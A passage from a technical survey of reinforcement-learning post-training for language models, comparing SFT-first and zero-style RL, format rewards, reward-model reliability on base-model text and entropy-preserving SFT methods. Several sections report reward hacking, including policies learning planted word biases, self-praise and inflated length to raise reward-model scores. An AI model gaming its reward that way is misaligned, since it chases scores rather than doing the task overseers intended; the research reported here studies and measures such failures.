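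Zeng and colleagues did this for Mistral-Small-24B on two sets of competition problems. The RL-trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 128. They take this as evidence that RL improved the model's reasoning instead of just picking out its better answers. It is also good evidence that formatting alone doesn't explain the gap, though a base model that very rarely uses the required format could still fail many hard problems in 128 attempts.

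A second control compares the RL-trained model with a version of the same base that already follows formats. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, Hu and colleagues report 55.1% for the Qwen2.5-32B base model, 69.2% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version and 74.4% for their RL-trained model. The instruction-tuned model's 14-point lead over the base may come largely from following the format. The RL-trained model's 5-point lead over the instruction-tuned model probably doesn't, since the latter should already follow the format.

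Researchers can also train with a spurious reward, which carries no information about whether an answer is right. If accuracy rises about as much as it does with a real reward, the information in the real reward can't explain the improvement. Choshen and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2019 with a constant reward, which reproduced almost all of the gain in translation. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not see this effect when their model had more to learn from the task.

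In mathematics, the natural format-only reward is one for any boxed number, right or wrong. By the same reasoning, this would raise accuracy most in a model that can already solve many problems but rarely boxes its answers. A large gain from this reward on Qwen2.5-Math with an unsuitable template would therefore mean that the model had a lot of unused ability under that template, not that correctness is irrelevant in RL.

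### Why Llama learned less than Qwen

Formatting does not explain every difference between base models. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

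Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, so RL had more to reinforce.

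To test this, they fine-tuned the models on sets of worked puzzles before RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the puzzle solutions, and each set showed a particular combination of habits.

| Llama's fine-tuning examples before RL | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | About 30% to 35% |
| Reasoning with all four habits | About as good as Qwen |
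| The same habits, but only wrong solutions | The same as with correct solutions |

The examples in the second row had a place for reasoning but no reasoning in it, and they hardly helped, so Llama lacked more than the right format on this task. The last row shows that the examples didn't need to contain correct solutions, as long as they demonstrated useful ways of searching for one.

The empty examples even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it had started with. A short SFT stage can therefore remove habits that RL needs as well as add them. Zeng and colleagues likewise found a decline after SFT on short solutions.

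Gandhi and colleagues even call these habits necessary for this kind of improvement, but *SimpleRL-Zoo* suggests that a model can start with very little of them. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50% during RL, with no SFT. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B also came to check their work and try several cases three to four times as often as before. Even at nearly 0%, RL has a few examples to reinforce, and these models were larger than the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Scale may help, because Gandhi and colleagues found most of the habits more often in Llama-3.1-70B, though it still rarely backtracked.

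### A Llama model that never got a reward

In the clearest failure, RL produced no improvement. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. The cards appear as text or as an image. A program checks the proposed equation, and the model can revise it over several turns.

Chu and colleagues started their main experiments with SFT. When they left it out on the text version, every RL run failed. The model followed instructions so poorly that the program could not extract an answer to score, which left no reward to learn from. They conclude that SFT was necessary here to stabilize the output format.

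The game closely resembles Countdown, on which a smaller Llama model reached about 30% with RL alone, so neither arithmetic puzzles nor Llama models in general explain the failure. Images weren't the cause either, since the failed runs used text. The instructions and the answer format each setup required may explain the different results, but nobody has run the two models under the same conditions.

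Not every model that handles images needs SFT first, either. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model with 1,500 steps of GRPO and no SFT stage, and reports that this was more effective than SFT on the same dataset.

The paper by Chu and colleagues takes its title from another result, on how models handle changed rules. They trained models with the jack, queen and king each counting as 10, then tested them with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. Further SFT lowered the success rate under the new rules from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. In a text-based navigation task, SFT reduced per-step accuracy under new rules from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%.

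Their experiments thus support a short SFT stage rather than a long one. SFT made the answers readable, which RL required, but more SFT fitted the model too closely to the exact rules in its examples.

### Tool calls give a model more ways to fail

A model that answers mathematics problems only has to format its final answer correctly, by putting it in a box. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools over several turns, has to write every tool call in a form the software can execute and then give a final answer, so one malformed call can spoil an otherwise good attempt.

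Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, train such an agent to turn written planning problems into code for an optimization program. A company might describe its trucks, warehouses and delivery costs, and the agent has to write code that finds the cheapest plan. It can run code, read the errors and try again. The reward has three parts:

- 0.1 points if the response contains the opening and closing tags that surround the output of executed code
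- 0.2 points if the parser can extract a code block from the final answer
- 1 point if that code runs and its result agrees with the reference to within 0.001

The last part of the reward depends on the second, because nothing runs if the parser can't extract the code. A correct program in the wrong form therefore earns at most 0.1, while a wrong program in the right form can earn up to 0.3. Lu and colleagues include the small rewards to discourage invalid output, which would prevent any check of the result. These rewards are small enough compared with the point for a correct result that an agent can't do well by formatting alone. It also gets the 0.1 only once per attempt, however many tools it calls.

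Here, failing to stop means running code for too many turns. The agent has eight turns, including the one for its final answer. If it runs code in all eight, it can't submit an answer, even if it has already found the right solution.

The search agent in *What Broke & Why* had the same basic problem and needed SFT before its output could be graded. The book is now titled *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, and in it Verma (2026) recommends working in a fixed order, getting SFT right first and then adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero. If extra reward components later lead the model to collect points without solving the task, Verma recommends making them depend on a correct answer.

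If the reward is stuck at zero, Verma advises checking whether the scores in each group differ, whether the program extracts answers properly and whether the format reward works. These checks take little effort compared with adding an SFT stage. A flat reward can mean that the task is too hard or that the parser is missing correct answers. Reading a few dozen rollouts will usually show which it is.

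### Chat text in the pretraining data

Many recent base models follow a chat-style template on the first try without any SFT. The most likely reason is that their pretraining text contains many questions with answers, including conversations with chatbots, so they have learned that a helpful reply often follows a question.

The Qwen models are the best-known case. Zeng and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's instruction-following to the large amount of model-written text in its pretraining data. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. They suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer, which would explain why the model does best without a template. If so, they say, these base models already resemble models that have had SFT.

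DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base included similar material, though less deliberately, because some of the web pages contain many answers written by OpenAI's models. Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that the model still didn't reliably answer questions without a template. But a short template is enough to make a model trained on many such exchanges continue the text as another one.

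Pretraining and SFT use nearly the same loss, so a base model that has trained on a million answered questions has already had much of the benefit of SFT, even if its RL run is described as "without SFT". GPT-2 and the early GPT-3 trained on far less question-and-answer text, so a successful zero-style run on Qwen2.5 does not show that OpenAI could have skipped SFT in 2022.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such data on Llama-3.2-3B. RL improved the original base model only slightly. They then made two new versions, one by continuing its pretraining on mathematical web text, and the other by training that version further on questions joined to their answers. Both improved much more under the same RL. The added text taught mathematics as well as the form of an answer, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Developers now often deliberately add such data during mid-training.

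## Reward models asked to score base-model text

When a base model ignores the required format, the parser finds no answer and a rule-based reward returns zero. A reward model has no such check and scores every text, even a list of new questions unlike anything in the comparisons it was trained on.

Suppose a base model responds to "Why is the sky blue?" eight times. Four outputs are lists of other questions, and four reword the original question repeatedly for a page. All eight are useless, so people would have no good reason to prefer either kind. The table shows three ways a reward model might score them.

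| Score for the lists | Score for the repetitions | Implied chance that a labeler prefers a repetition | GRPO advantages (lists, repetitions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | −2.00 | 50% | 0, 0 |
| −2.00 | −1.99 | 50.2% | −1, +1 |
| −2.00 | −1.50 | 62% | −1, +1 |

The percentages follow from the reward-model loss, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability. The policy learns nothing from this prompt if the scores are equal, but it learns to repeat the question if they differ. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, a difference of 0.01 has practically the same effect as one of 0.5.

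Random errors like this would partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bias would not. The reward models that Stiennon and colleagues trained favored long summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. If a reward model with this bias scored eight rambling outputs, training would reinforce the longest.

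The problem is much less serious if one of the eight outputs is a proper answer and scores well above the rest. If it scores 1 and the other seven each score −2, its advantage is +2.65 and each of theirs is −0.38. The reward model then doesn't have to rank the bad outputs sensibly, as long as it scores proper answers higher.

### How accurate are reward models on unfamiliar text?

Before reward models were common in language-model training, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) warned in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on data like their training data. They illustrated the danger with Atari games, freezing a fully trained reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

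*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes two ways in which the data a reward model scores can differ from its training data. In a prompt shift, the questions are different. In a response shift, the questions are of the same kind but the answers come from a different source, such as another model. A reward model trained on the outputs of fine-tuned models faces a response shift when it scores a base model's text.

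In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested both shifts on a reward model for English summaries. They translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked how often the model still gave the better summary the higher score, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
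|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Unfamiliar summaries worsened both measures more than unfamiliar posts did.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words. With a moderate number of changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on normal text. If the reward model had similarly low confidence on base-model text, its scores for the two responses in a pair would differ only slightly, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge the difference. The policy would then train on these pairs as strongly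 as on clear ones. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, would keep their influence small.

These results are only a rough guide to base-model text. The experiment used one reward model, and neither a translated summary nor a scrambled one is much like a worksheet of new questions. A change of subject may matter less than a change in the kind of output. Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger reward model on Reddit summaries and tested it on news summaries, which changed the subject but not the kind of output. The model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

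### Moving away from familiar text

A policy can also start with outputs like those the reward model was trained on and move away from them during RL. Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty partly to prevent this. The penalty can prevent it only if the reward model has seen text like the reference model's, which may not be true when the reference is a base model.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgments are expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of people. Gao and colleagues trained other reward models to imitate it, optimized policies against the imitations and checked the results with the gold model. For RL, their fitted curve for the gold score is

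$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its initial version $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps rising. In experiments with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size and $\beta$ changed smoothly with size, so it was possible to predict the peak.

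*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "over-optimization" for the falling part of the curve, where a higher score from the reward model comes with a lower true reward. The paper criticizes earlier work for often taking the reward model as given, without examining how far the policy can safely move based on the comparisons used to train it.

The curve doesn't directly describe RL from a base model. A base model starts out continuing documents, so RL may first have to change it a lot before it produces the kind of text the reward model can score reliably. Further training could then push it past that text, as it can with any other policy. The KL divergence from the base model would reflect both changes, so a large value wouldn't necessarily indicate over-optimization.

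### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge it by. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three answers. A reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order, and gives 1 to an excellent answer that the policy almost never writes. The reward model ranks all four answers correctly, but its scores for the three the policy usually writes barely differ.

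The paper builds on the 2023 theorem about equal scores, which limits the size of the gradient. The new theorem limits the speed of the whole training run. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

If the average variance of the scores is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. It does not depend directly on the reward model's accuracy. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, Razin and colleagues also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

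They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model that had first gone through SFT. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labeled by ArmoRM, varying how many came from the policy's own answers and how many from an existing dataset of other models' answers. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores. Here are five of the seven scorers:

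| Scorer | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

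Training with the perfectly accurate but compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM, the reward it was imitating. In longer runs, gains from training on the imitations leveled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

The third row of the table matters most for base models. A reward model with 76.2% accuracy on a standard dataset was right about only 58.7% of pairs generated by the policy. Razin and colleagues report that training with reward models of this type worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises without better performance on the task. Text from a raw base model might be even less familiar to the reward model, but the experiments didn't test this because all their policies had been through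 SFT or instruction tuning.

In a further experiment with several policies and public reward models, the best reward model depended on the policy. A reward model that works well for a language model after SFT may therefore be a poor choice for that language model before SFT.

These experiments mainly used RLOO, an RL method that compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it, as GRPO does, should make compressed scores less of a problem, but it also enlarges meaningless differences, like those between the eight useless outputs in the example.

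### DeepSeek's last 400 steps

DeepSeek used learned rewards cautiously even after two rounds of SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the second RL stage ran for 1,700 steps and included general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek had tried to remove obvious biases from its helpfulness reward model. It had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs whose average scores clearly differed. It also made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the final dataset of 66,000 pairs. It trained a separate safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe.

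The policy in this stage had already trained on about 800,000 examples, so the reward hacking can't have come from skipping SFT. SFT can bring the policy's first outputs closer to the text the reward model was trained on, but it doesn't stop the policy from later finding flawed outputs that score highly. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards, so that run doesn't show how well a reward model would have scored raw outputs from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

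### Training base models to chat

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tried this directly on two smaller base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In their method, the model plans a response before writing it, and a reward model then scores the response. They used a reward model from the Skywork series, trained on human preferences. Training used about 7,500 real user requests, with eight responses to each, and a KL coefficient of only 0.001.

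To get usable text from the base models, the researchers put each request in a template much like R1-Zero's, with separate tags for the plan and the response. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on about 6,000 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then ran the same RL on them.

The table gives averages over three chat benchmarks. One of them runs from −100 to 100, so an average can be negative.

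| Training method | Llama, from base | Llama, after SFT | Qwen, from base | Qwen, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | −28.7 | 11.5 | −20.8 | 18.8 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 35.4 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| PPO | 13.4 | 25.2 | −19.4 | 29.4 |
| DPO | −21.1 | 21.7 | 3.7 | 25.7 |

With GRPO, the reward model gave both base models a useful signal. They scored higher than the copies trained only with SFT, and more than 5 points above the instruction-tuned versions that Meta and Alibaba released (10.1 and 23.1). This is strong evidence that a reward model can train a base model.

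Starting with SFT still gave better results, by 20 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen. The smaller gap for Qwen fits the evidence that its pretraining data already contained many answered questions. In creative writing, starting with SFT gave an advantage of 32 points for Llama and 12 for Qwen. Some of this advantage may come from imitating Gemini, which writes much better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more familiar outputs.

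The choice of algorithm mattered far more without SFT. For DPO, Bhaskar and colleagues sampled all the answers from the initial model before training, so in the runs without SFT the reward model compared only base-model outputs, and Llama barely improved. GRPO kept sampling from the current policy. Once a few proper answers had earned high scores, later groups would contain more of them, and the reward model would be scoring increasingly familiar text. This could plausibly explain the difference between DPO and GRPO, but the experiment doesn't test it. The explanation also doesn't account for why PPO, which samples new answers too, failed on Qwen and worked on Llama.

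The quality of the reward model made a large difference in experiments on the fine-tuned Llama model. A newer Skywork model raised the chat average from 35.4 to 39.0, while training with ArmoRM reached only 14.8, barely above the 11.5 before RL. ArmoRM's scores for Pythia's answers also had fairly low variance in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. Low variance may partly explain the poor result here too, although the policy was different.

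In another test, the reward model scored the plan along with the response, and the average over all seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the reward model isn't well calibrated for reasoning. Reward models are trained mostly on finished answers, so even a good plan is unfamiliar to them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward that excludes the reasoning.

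### Did the scores reflect better answers?

The policy could also learn unwanted behavior from the same reward model. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues added half a standard deviation to the score of any response containing the word "absolutely". In the model that planned before answering, the share of responses containing the word rose from 1% to 96% within 70 steps. A version that answered directly took about 100 steps to reach that level.

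Without any planted flaw, RL made the planning model's responses 170 words longer on average. The share of responses that ended with an invitation to continue the conversation rose by 23 percentage points, and the share that praised their own answer rose by 22 points. These tests started from SFT models, which again shows that SFT doesn't prevent reward hacking.

The chat benchmarks use language models as judges, and a judge may share some of the reward model's biases. Two of the three benchmarks adjust for length or style, which reduces this risk. In a blind test on 50 prompts, people preferred the planning model to the direct-answer version 62% of the time. But both models had gone through SFT first, so the test doesn't confirm the gains of the models trained directly from a base model.

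### Long documents and extra pretraining

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, applied GRPO to the base model Qwen2.5-32B to produce texts of thousands of words. They removed the KL penalty entirely and combined three rewards:

- The length reward is highest when the text falls within a target range. For a 3,000-word essay, the range might be 2,700 to 3,300 words, and a text of 1,350 words would get half the reward.
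- The writing reward comes from a reward model based on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on human preferences.
- The format reward requires one section of planning followed by one answer, and penalizes repetition.

The repetition penalty is important because a model could otherwise reach the target length by writing nearly the same paragraph again and again. To keep one reward from drowning out the others, Wu and colleagues put each on the same scale within a group and averaged the resulting advantages:

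$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\big)$$

This limits the harm from a meaningless writing score. If a well-formed text of the right length gets +1 for length, +1 for format and −1 for writing, its combined advantage is still +0.33. The length and format rewards can therefore guide the policy towards complete, properly structured texts while the writing reward is unreliable.

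The model prompted to plan began with writing scores close to zero, below those of a version that answered directly. Its scores rose as it learned the required structure and eventually overtook the other version's. The table gives Elo ratings, which summarize wins and losses against other models, on the researchers' own writing benchmark.

| Training | From Qwen2.5-32B | After extra pretraining |
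|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 964 | 971 |
| RL, direct answer | 668 | Not reported |
| RL, planning first | 1,221 | 1,447 |

RL beat SFT only when the model planned before answering. When the model answered directly, RL ended almost 300 points behind SFT. The paper doesn't report results for the same RL applied after SFT, so it can't show whether a supervised start would have helped.

The extra pretraining used 30 billion tokens of books, reports and academic papers. It improved the writing and length scores from the first RL step, and the model began above 1,000 on the benchmark. But 1% of the data, about 300 million tokens, consisted of reasoning and planning written by the earlier RL-trained model, included partly to teach the format. With these worked examples, the stage served partly as a cold start. The abstract's claim to use no annotated or synthetic data is therefore too strong, particularly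 since the writing reward also depended on human labels.

Qwen2.5-72B was both the benchmark's judge and the starting point for the writing reward model, which could have inflated the gains. But Wu and colleagues also report favorable results from GPT-4.1 and from three human annotators, who compared the final model with DeepSeek-R1 and a larger Qwen model. The writing reward didn't cover detailed factual accuracy, which is a serious limitation for reports.

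### Replacing the reward model with references or rubrics

One alternative to a learned reward model is BLEUBERI, a 2025 method that uses BLEU, a formula that scores an answer by the runs of words it shares with a reference answer. This leaves no neural network that might score strange text wrongly. In a comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues on chat and creative writing, BLEUBERI models trained from base averaged 11.6 for Llama and 19.7 for Qwen, while their own models, trained from base with a learned reward, averaged 24.0 and 30.2. The training setups differed in other ways too, but the learned reward was evidently good enough to compete with one based on references.

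Reward models trained on preferences are worse than programs at checking exact instructions. After GRPO, the fine-tuned Llama model's score on IFEval fell from 56.0 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has difficulty determining whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check easily, such as not using commas.

Rubrics and checklists fall between rules and overall preferences. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each of several requirements. For the question about the sky, these might include naming the scattering of light and explaining why blue light scatters more than red. A careful judge would score both the list of questions and the repeated question zero on every requirement. This removes the meaningless difference between their scores, but a group with equal scores gives the policy nothing to learn from, so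 it still needs to produce an answer that meets at least one requirement.

A supervised stage can supply such answers, and studies of rubric rewards often include one or start from a model that has already been through one. In the 2026 work on heart-related medical questions, for instance, the model went through SFT before the rubric was applied. The checklist-trained model in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model. Neither result shows how well a rubric would work on a base model's outputs.

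## 2026: how much supervised training to do first, and who leaves it out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helps a model produce answers that RL can reward, but more SFT does not always help. In 2023, Razin and colleagues needed only 1% of the labeled examples for this stage, and long SFT on short solutions lowered Mistral-Small-24B's score after RL. By 2026, several groups were studying when to stop SFT and how to tell whether a model was ready for RL.

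### Stopping before the best score

During SFT, developers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and usually keep the one that scores highest on a test. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* finds that this checkpoint often isn't the best starting point for RL. The paper attributes this to "distributional forgetting", in which the model drifts too far from the base model's range of answers. This happens before ordinary overfitting, so checking for signs of overfitting doesn't catch it in time.

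The paper recommends watching the diversity of the model's output instead, and names two measures. One is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is 1.39 when four tokens each have a probability of 25%, and 0.17 when one of them has 97% and the others have 1% each. The other measure, self-BLEU, uses the translation score BLEU to compare each of the model's outputs with the others. A high self-BLEU means the outputs share many phrases, so diversity is low.

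The stopping rule is to keep the checkpoint at which diversity peaks. It may seem odd that imitation could raise diversity at all, but new habits can join the old ones before they replace them. Suppose a base model solves a kind of problem mostly by algebra, while the SFT examples solve it by trying cases. With made-up numbers:

| Point in SFT | Algebra | Trying cases | Entropy over the two methods |
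|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| End | 5% | 95% | 0.20 |

The final version may score best if most test problems suit the second method. But on a problem that needs algebra, 66% of the final version's groups of eight rollouts would contain no algebraic attempt, so RL would have nothing to reinforce in those groups. The same would be true of 0.4% of the middle version's groups.

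Diverse answers are useful only if some of them are good. A network that outputs random words has very high entropy. Razin and colleagues got no benefit on NarrativeQA from raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus. The rule makes sense for choosing among checkpoints that have all learned something from the examples.

The paper also proposes a modified loss, Adaptive Early-Stop Loss (AESL), which controls how strongly the model imitates single tokens and longer stretches of text. According to a blog summary, *Why the Best SFT Checkpoint May Hurt RL Performance* (Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing), AESL gives less weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and relaxes the loss on later tokens once the text before them fits the target well. The summary reports that AESL followed by RL beat both ordinary SFT followed by RL and RL alone.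 But two of the three starting models it lists, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were already instruction-tuned, so the "RL alone" runs on them did not start from a base model.

### Preserving entropy during SFT

Ordinary SFT raises the probability of one recorded continuation at every token, which tends to lower entropy on the training data. *Light-IF* (2025), a method for following complex instructions, limits this loss of entropy by training on only some of the tokens. It favors tokens to which the model gave a low probability, because these carry new information. It avoids positions where the model spread its probability over several options, because training there would make the alternatives less likely. For example, if a model gives similar probabilities to five ways of starting a proof, the method would tend to skip that choice and train on a later step where the model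 gave a high probability to a wrong continuation.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead limits how far SFT can move the policy, much as PPO does during RL. Models prepared this way kept higher entropy throughout RL than those prepared with ordinary SFT. They improved slowly at first but later overtook the others, so a developer who compared the two methods after a short RL run could have picked the worse one.

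Most of the 2026 work supports the same conclusion. Before RL, models trained with CurioSFT, the method in *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), produced more varied text than models trained with ordinary SFT. After RL, they scored an average of 5.0 points higher on six benchmarks (58.7 against 53.7) and 2.4 points higher on three others. A KL penalty during SFT, the more obvious remedy, slowed training and did little to preserve entropy.

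Agents show a similar pattern. *E3-TIR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason with tools, reports that SFT followed by RL performed well at first, then stalled or collapsed as entropy fell sharply. Late in training, attempts by the model trained with both fell into fewer distinct clusters than those of a model trained with RL alone.

But a supervised stage can also increase exploration. *ASTER* (2026) compared several starting points for tool-using agents and found that a cold start on examples with many tool interactions kept entropy highest during RL and gave the best final performance. The choice of examples therefore matters, as Gandhi and colleagues had found when a few sets of worked puzzles gave Llama habits it lacked.

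These results don't establish that high entropy causes better RL. In *ASTER*, the cold starts differed in both what they taught the model and how much variety they left in its outputs, and a method that preserves entropy may also preserve knowledge. Measuring entropy takes little compute and can warn of problems, but it doesn't replace running RL from two or three checkpoints.

### When a better SFT score leads to a worse final model

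*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* gives many counterexamples to the assumption that higher SFT scores lead to better results after RL. It finds that high scores can reflect simpler or more uniform training data. In some cases, RL from a model with an improved SFT score produced substantially worse results than RL from the base model.

In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with various SFT losses, then applied the same RL to all of them. One loss, which trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability, gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base the best score before RL and the worst after it.

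Zhang and colleagues also checked two other suggested predictors: pass@k for large $k$ (the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct) and the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers. Neither always preserved the ranking of the methods.

They trace the problem to the source of the examples. A stronger model might follow step A with steps B and C, which lead to the right answer. If the model in training learns to write A but would almost never write B and C, it will write A during RL and then fail because it can't continue from there.

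Their method, PEAR, gives each token in an example a weight that depends on what comes after it. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_\beta$ the model that wrote the example. The ratio of their probabilities for token $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

and the weight on the loss of token $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,\Delta_{t+1}\,\Delta_{t+2}\cdots\Delta_T$$

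where $\gamma = 0.999$ slightly discounts tokens with a long continuation. Suppose the stronger model gives B and C probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the model in training gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The product of the ratios is 0.06/0.72, or one twelfth, so the loss on A counts for only a twelfth as much. In practice, Zhang and colleagues cap each ratio, so that a single token can lower the weight by at most 8%. It takes a long implausible continuation to make the model ignore a token.

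The weight has to take later tokens into account. When Zhang and colleagues used only the current token's ratio, accuracy after RL on mathematics was lower than with ordinary SFT for three of four Qwen3 base models. With PEAR, it rose by 3 to 5 points for all four.

PEAR needs the probabilities that the example-writing model gave to the tokens it wrote, which closed models often don't provide. Approximating them with another model's probabilities also works. For examples written by Qwen3-8B, probabilities from Qwen3-32B gave about the same single-answer accuracy as Qwen3-8B's own.

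PEAR also improved instruction-following. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base with either ordinary SFT or PEAR, then ran GRPO on both versions. After RL, the ordinary version scored 37.34% on IFEval and the PEAR version scored 57.67%. On IF-Bench, another instruction-following test, the scores were 16.67% and 29.59%.

The paper's largest gains in mathematics warrant more caution. On DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, PEAR raised the average after RL from 14% to 39%, and the AIME 2024 score from 1% to 14%. But DeepSeek had reported 28.9% on AIME 2024 for the same model at release. Different limits on answer length may explain part of this gap. If they don't, ordinary SFT badly damaged a model that could already reason, and PEAR only reduced the damage.

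Zhang and colleagues included a control that most work on SFT lacks, in which they applied RL directly to the base model. They used one collection of puzzles for SFT and another, Enigmata, for RL and testing.

| Base model | RL only | SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

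On these puzzles, even ordinary SFT was far better than none. The fine-tuned models had trained on roughly 100,000 correct solutions written by the post-trained Qwen3-8B, so they benefited from a capable teacher as well as a better starting point. Still, the result shows that skipping SFT can hurt performance substantially even with Qwen base models, which handle zero-style training in mathematics unusually well.

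### RL on a model that has barely finished learning English

The strongest recent case for leaving out SFT comes from Bansal and colleagues, who also controlled pretraining by training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saving checkpoints. They ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL from each checkpoint until each run stopped improving. The training problems came from OpenMathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions.

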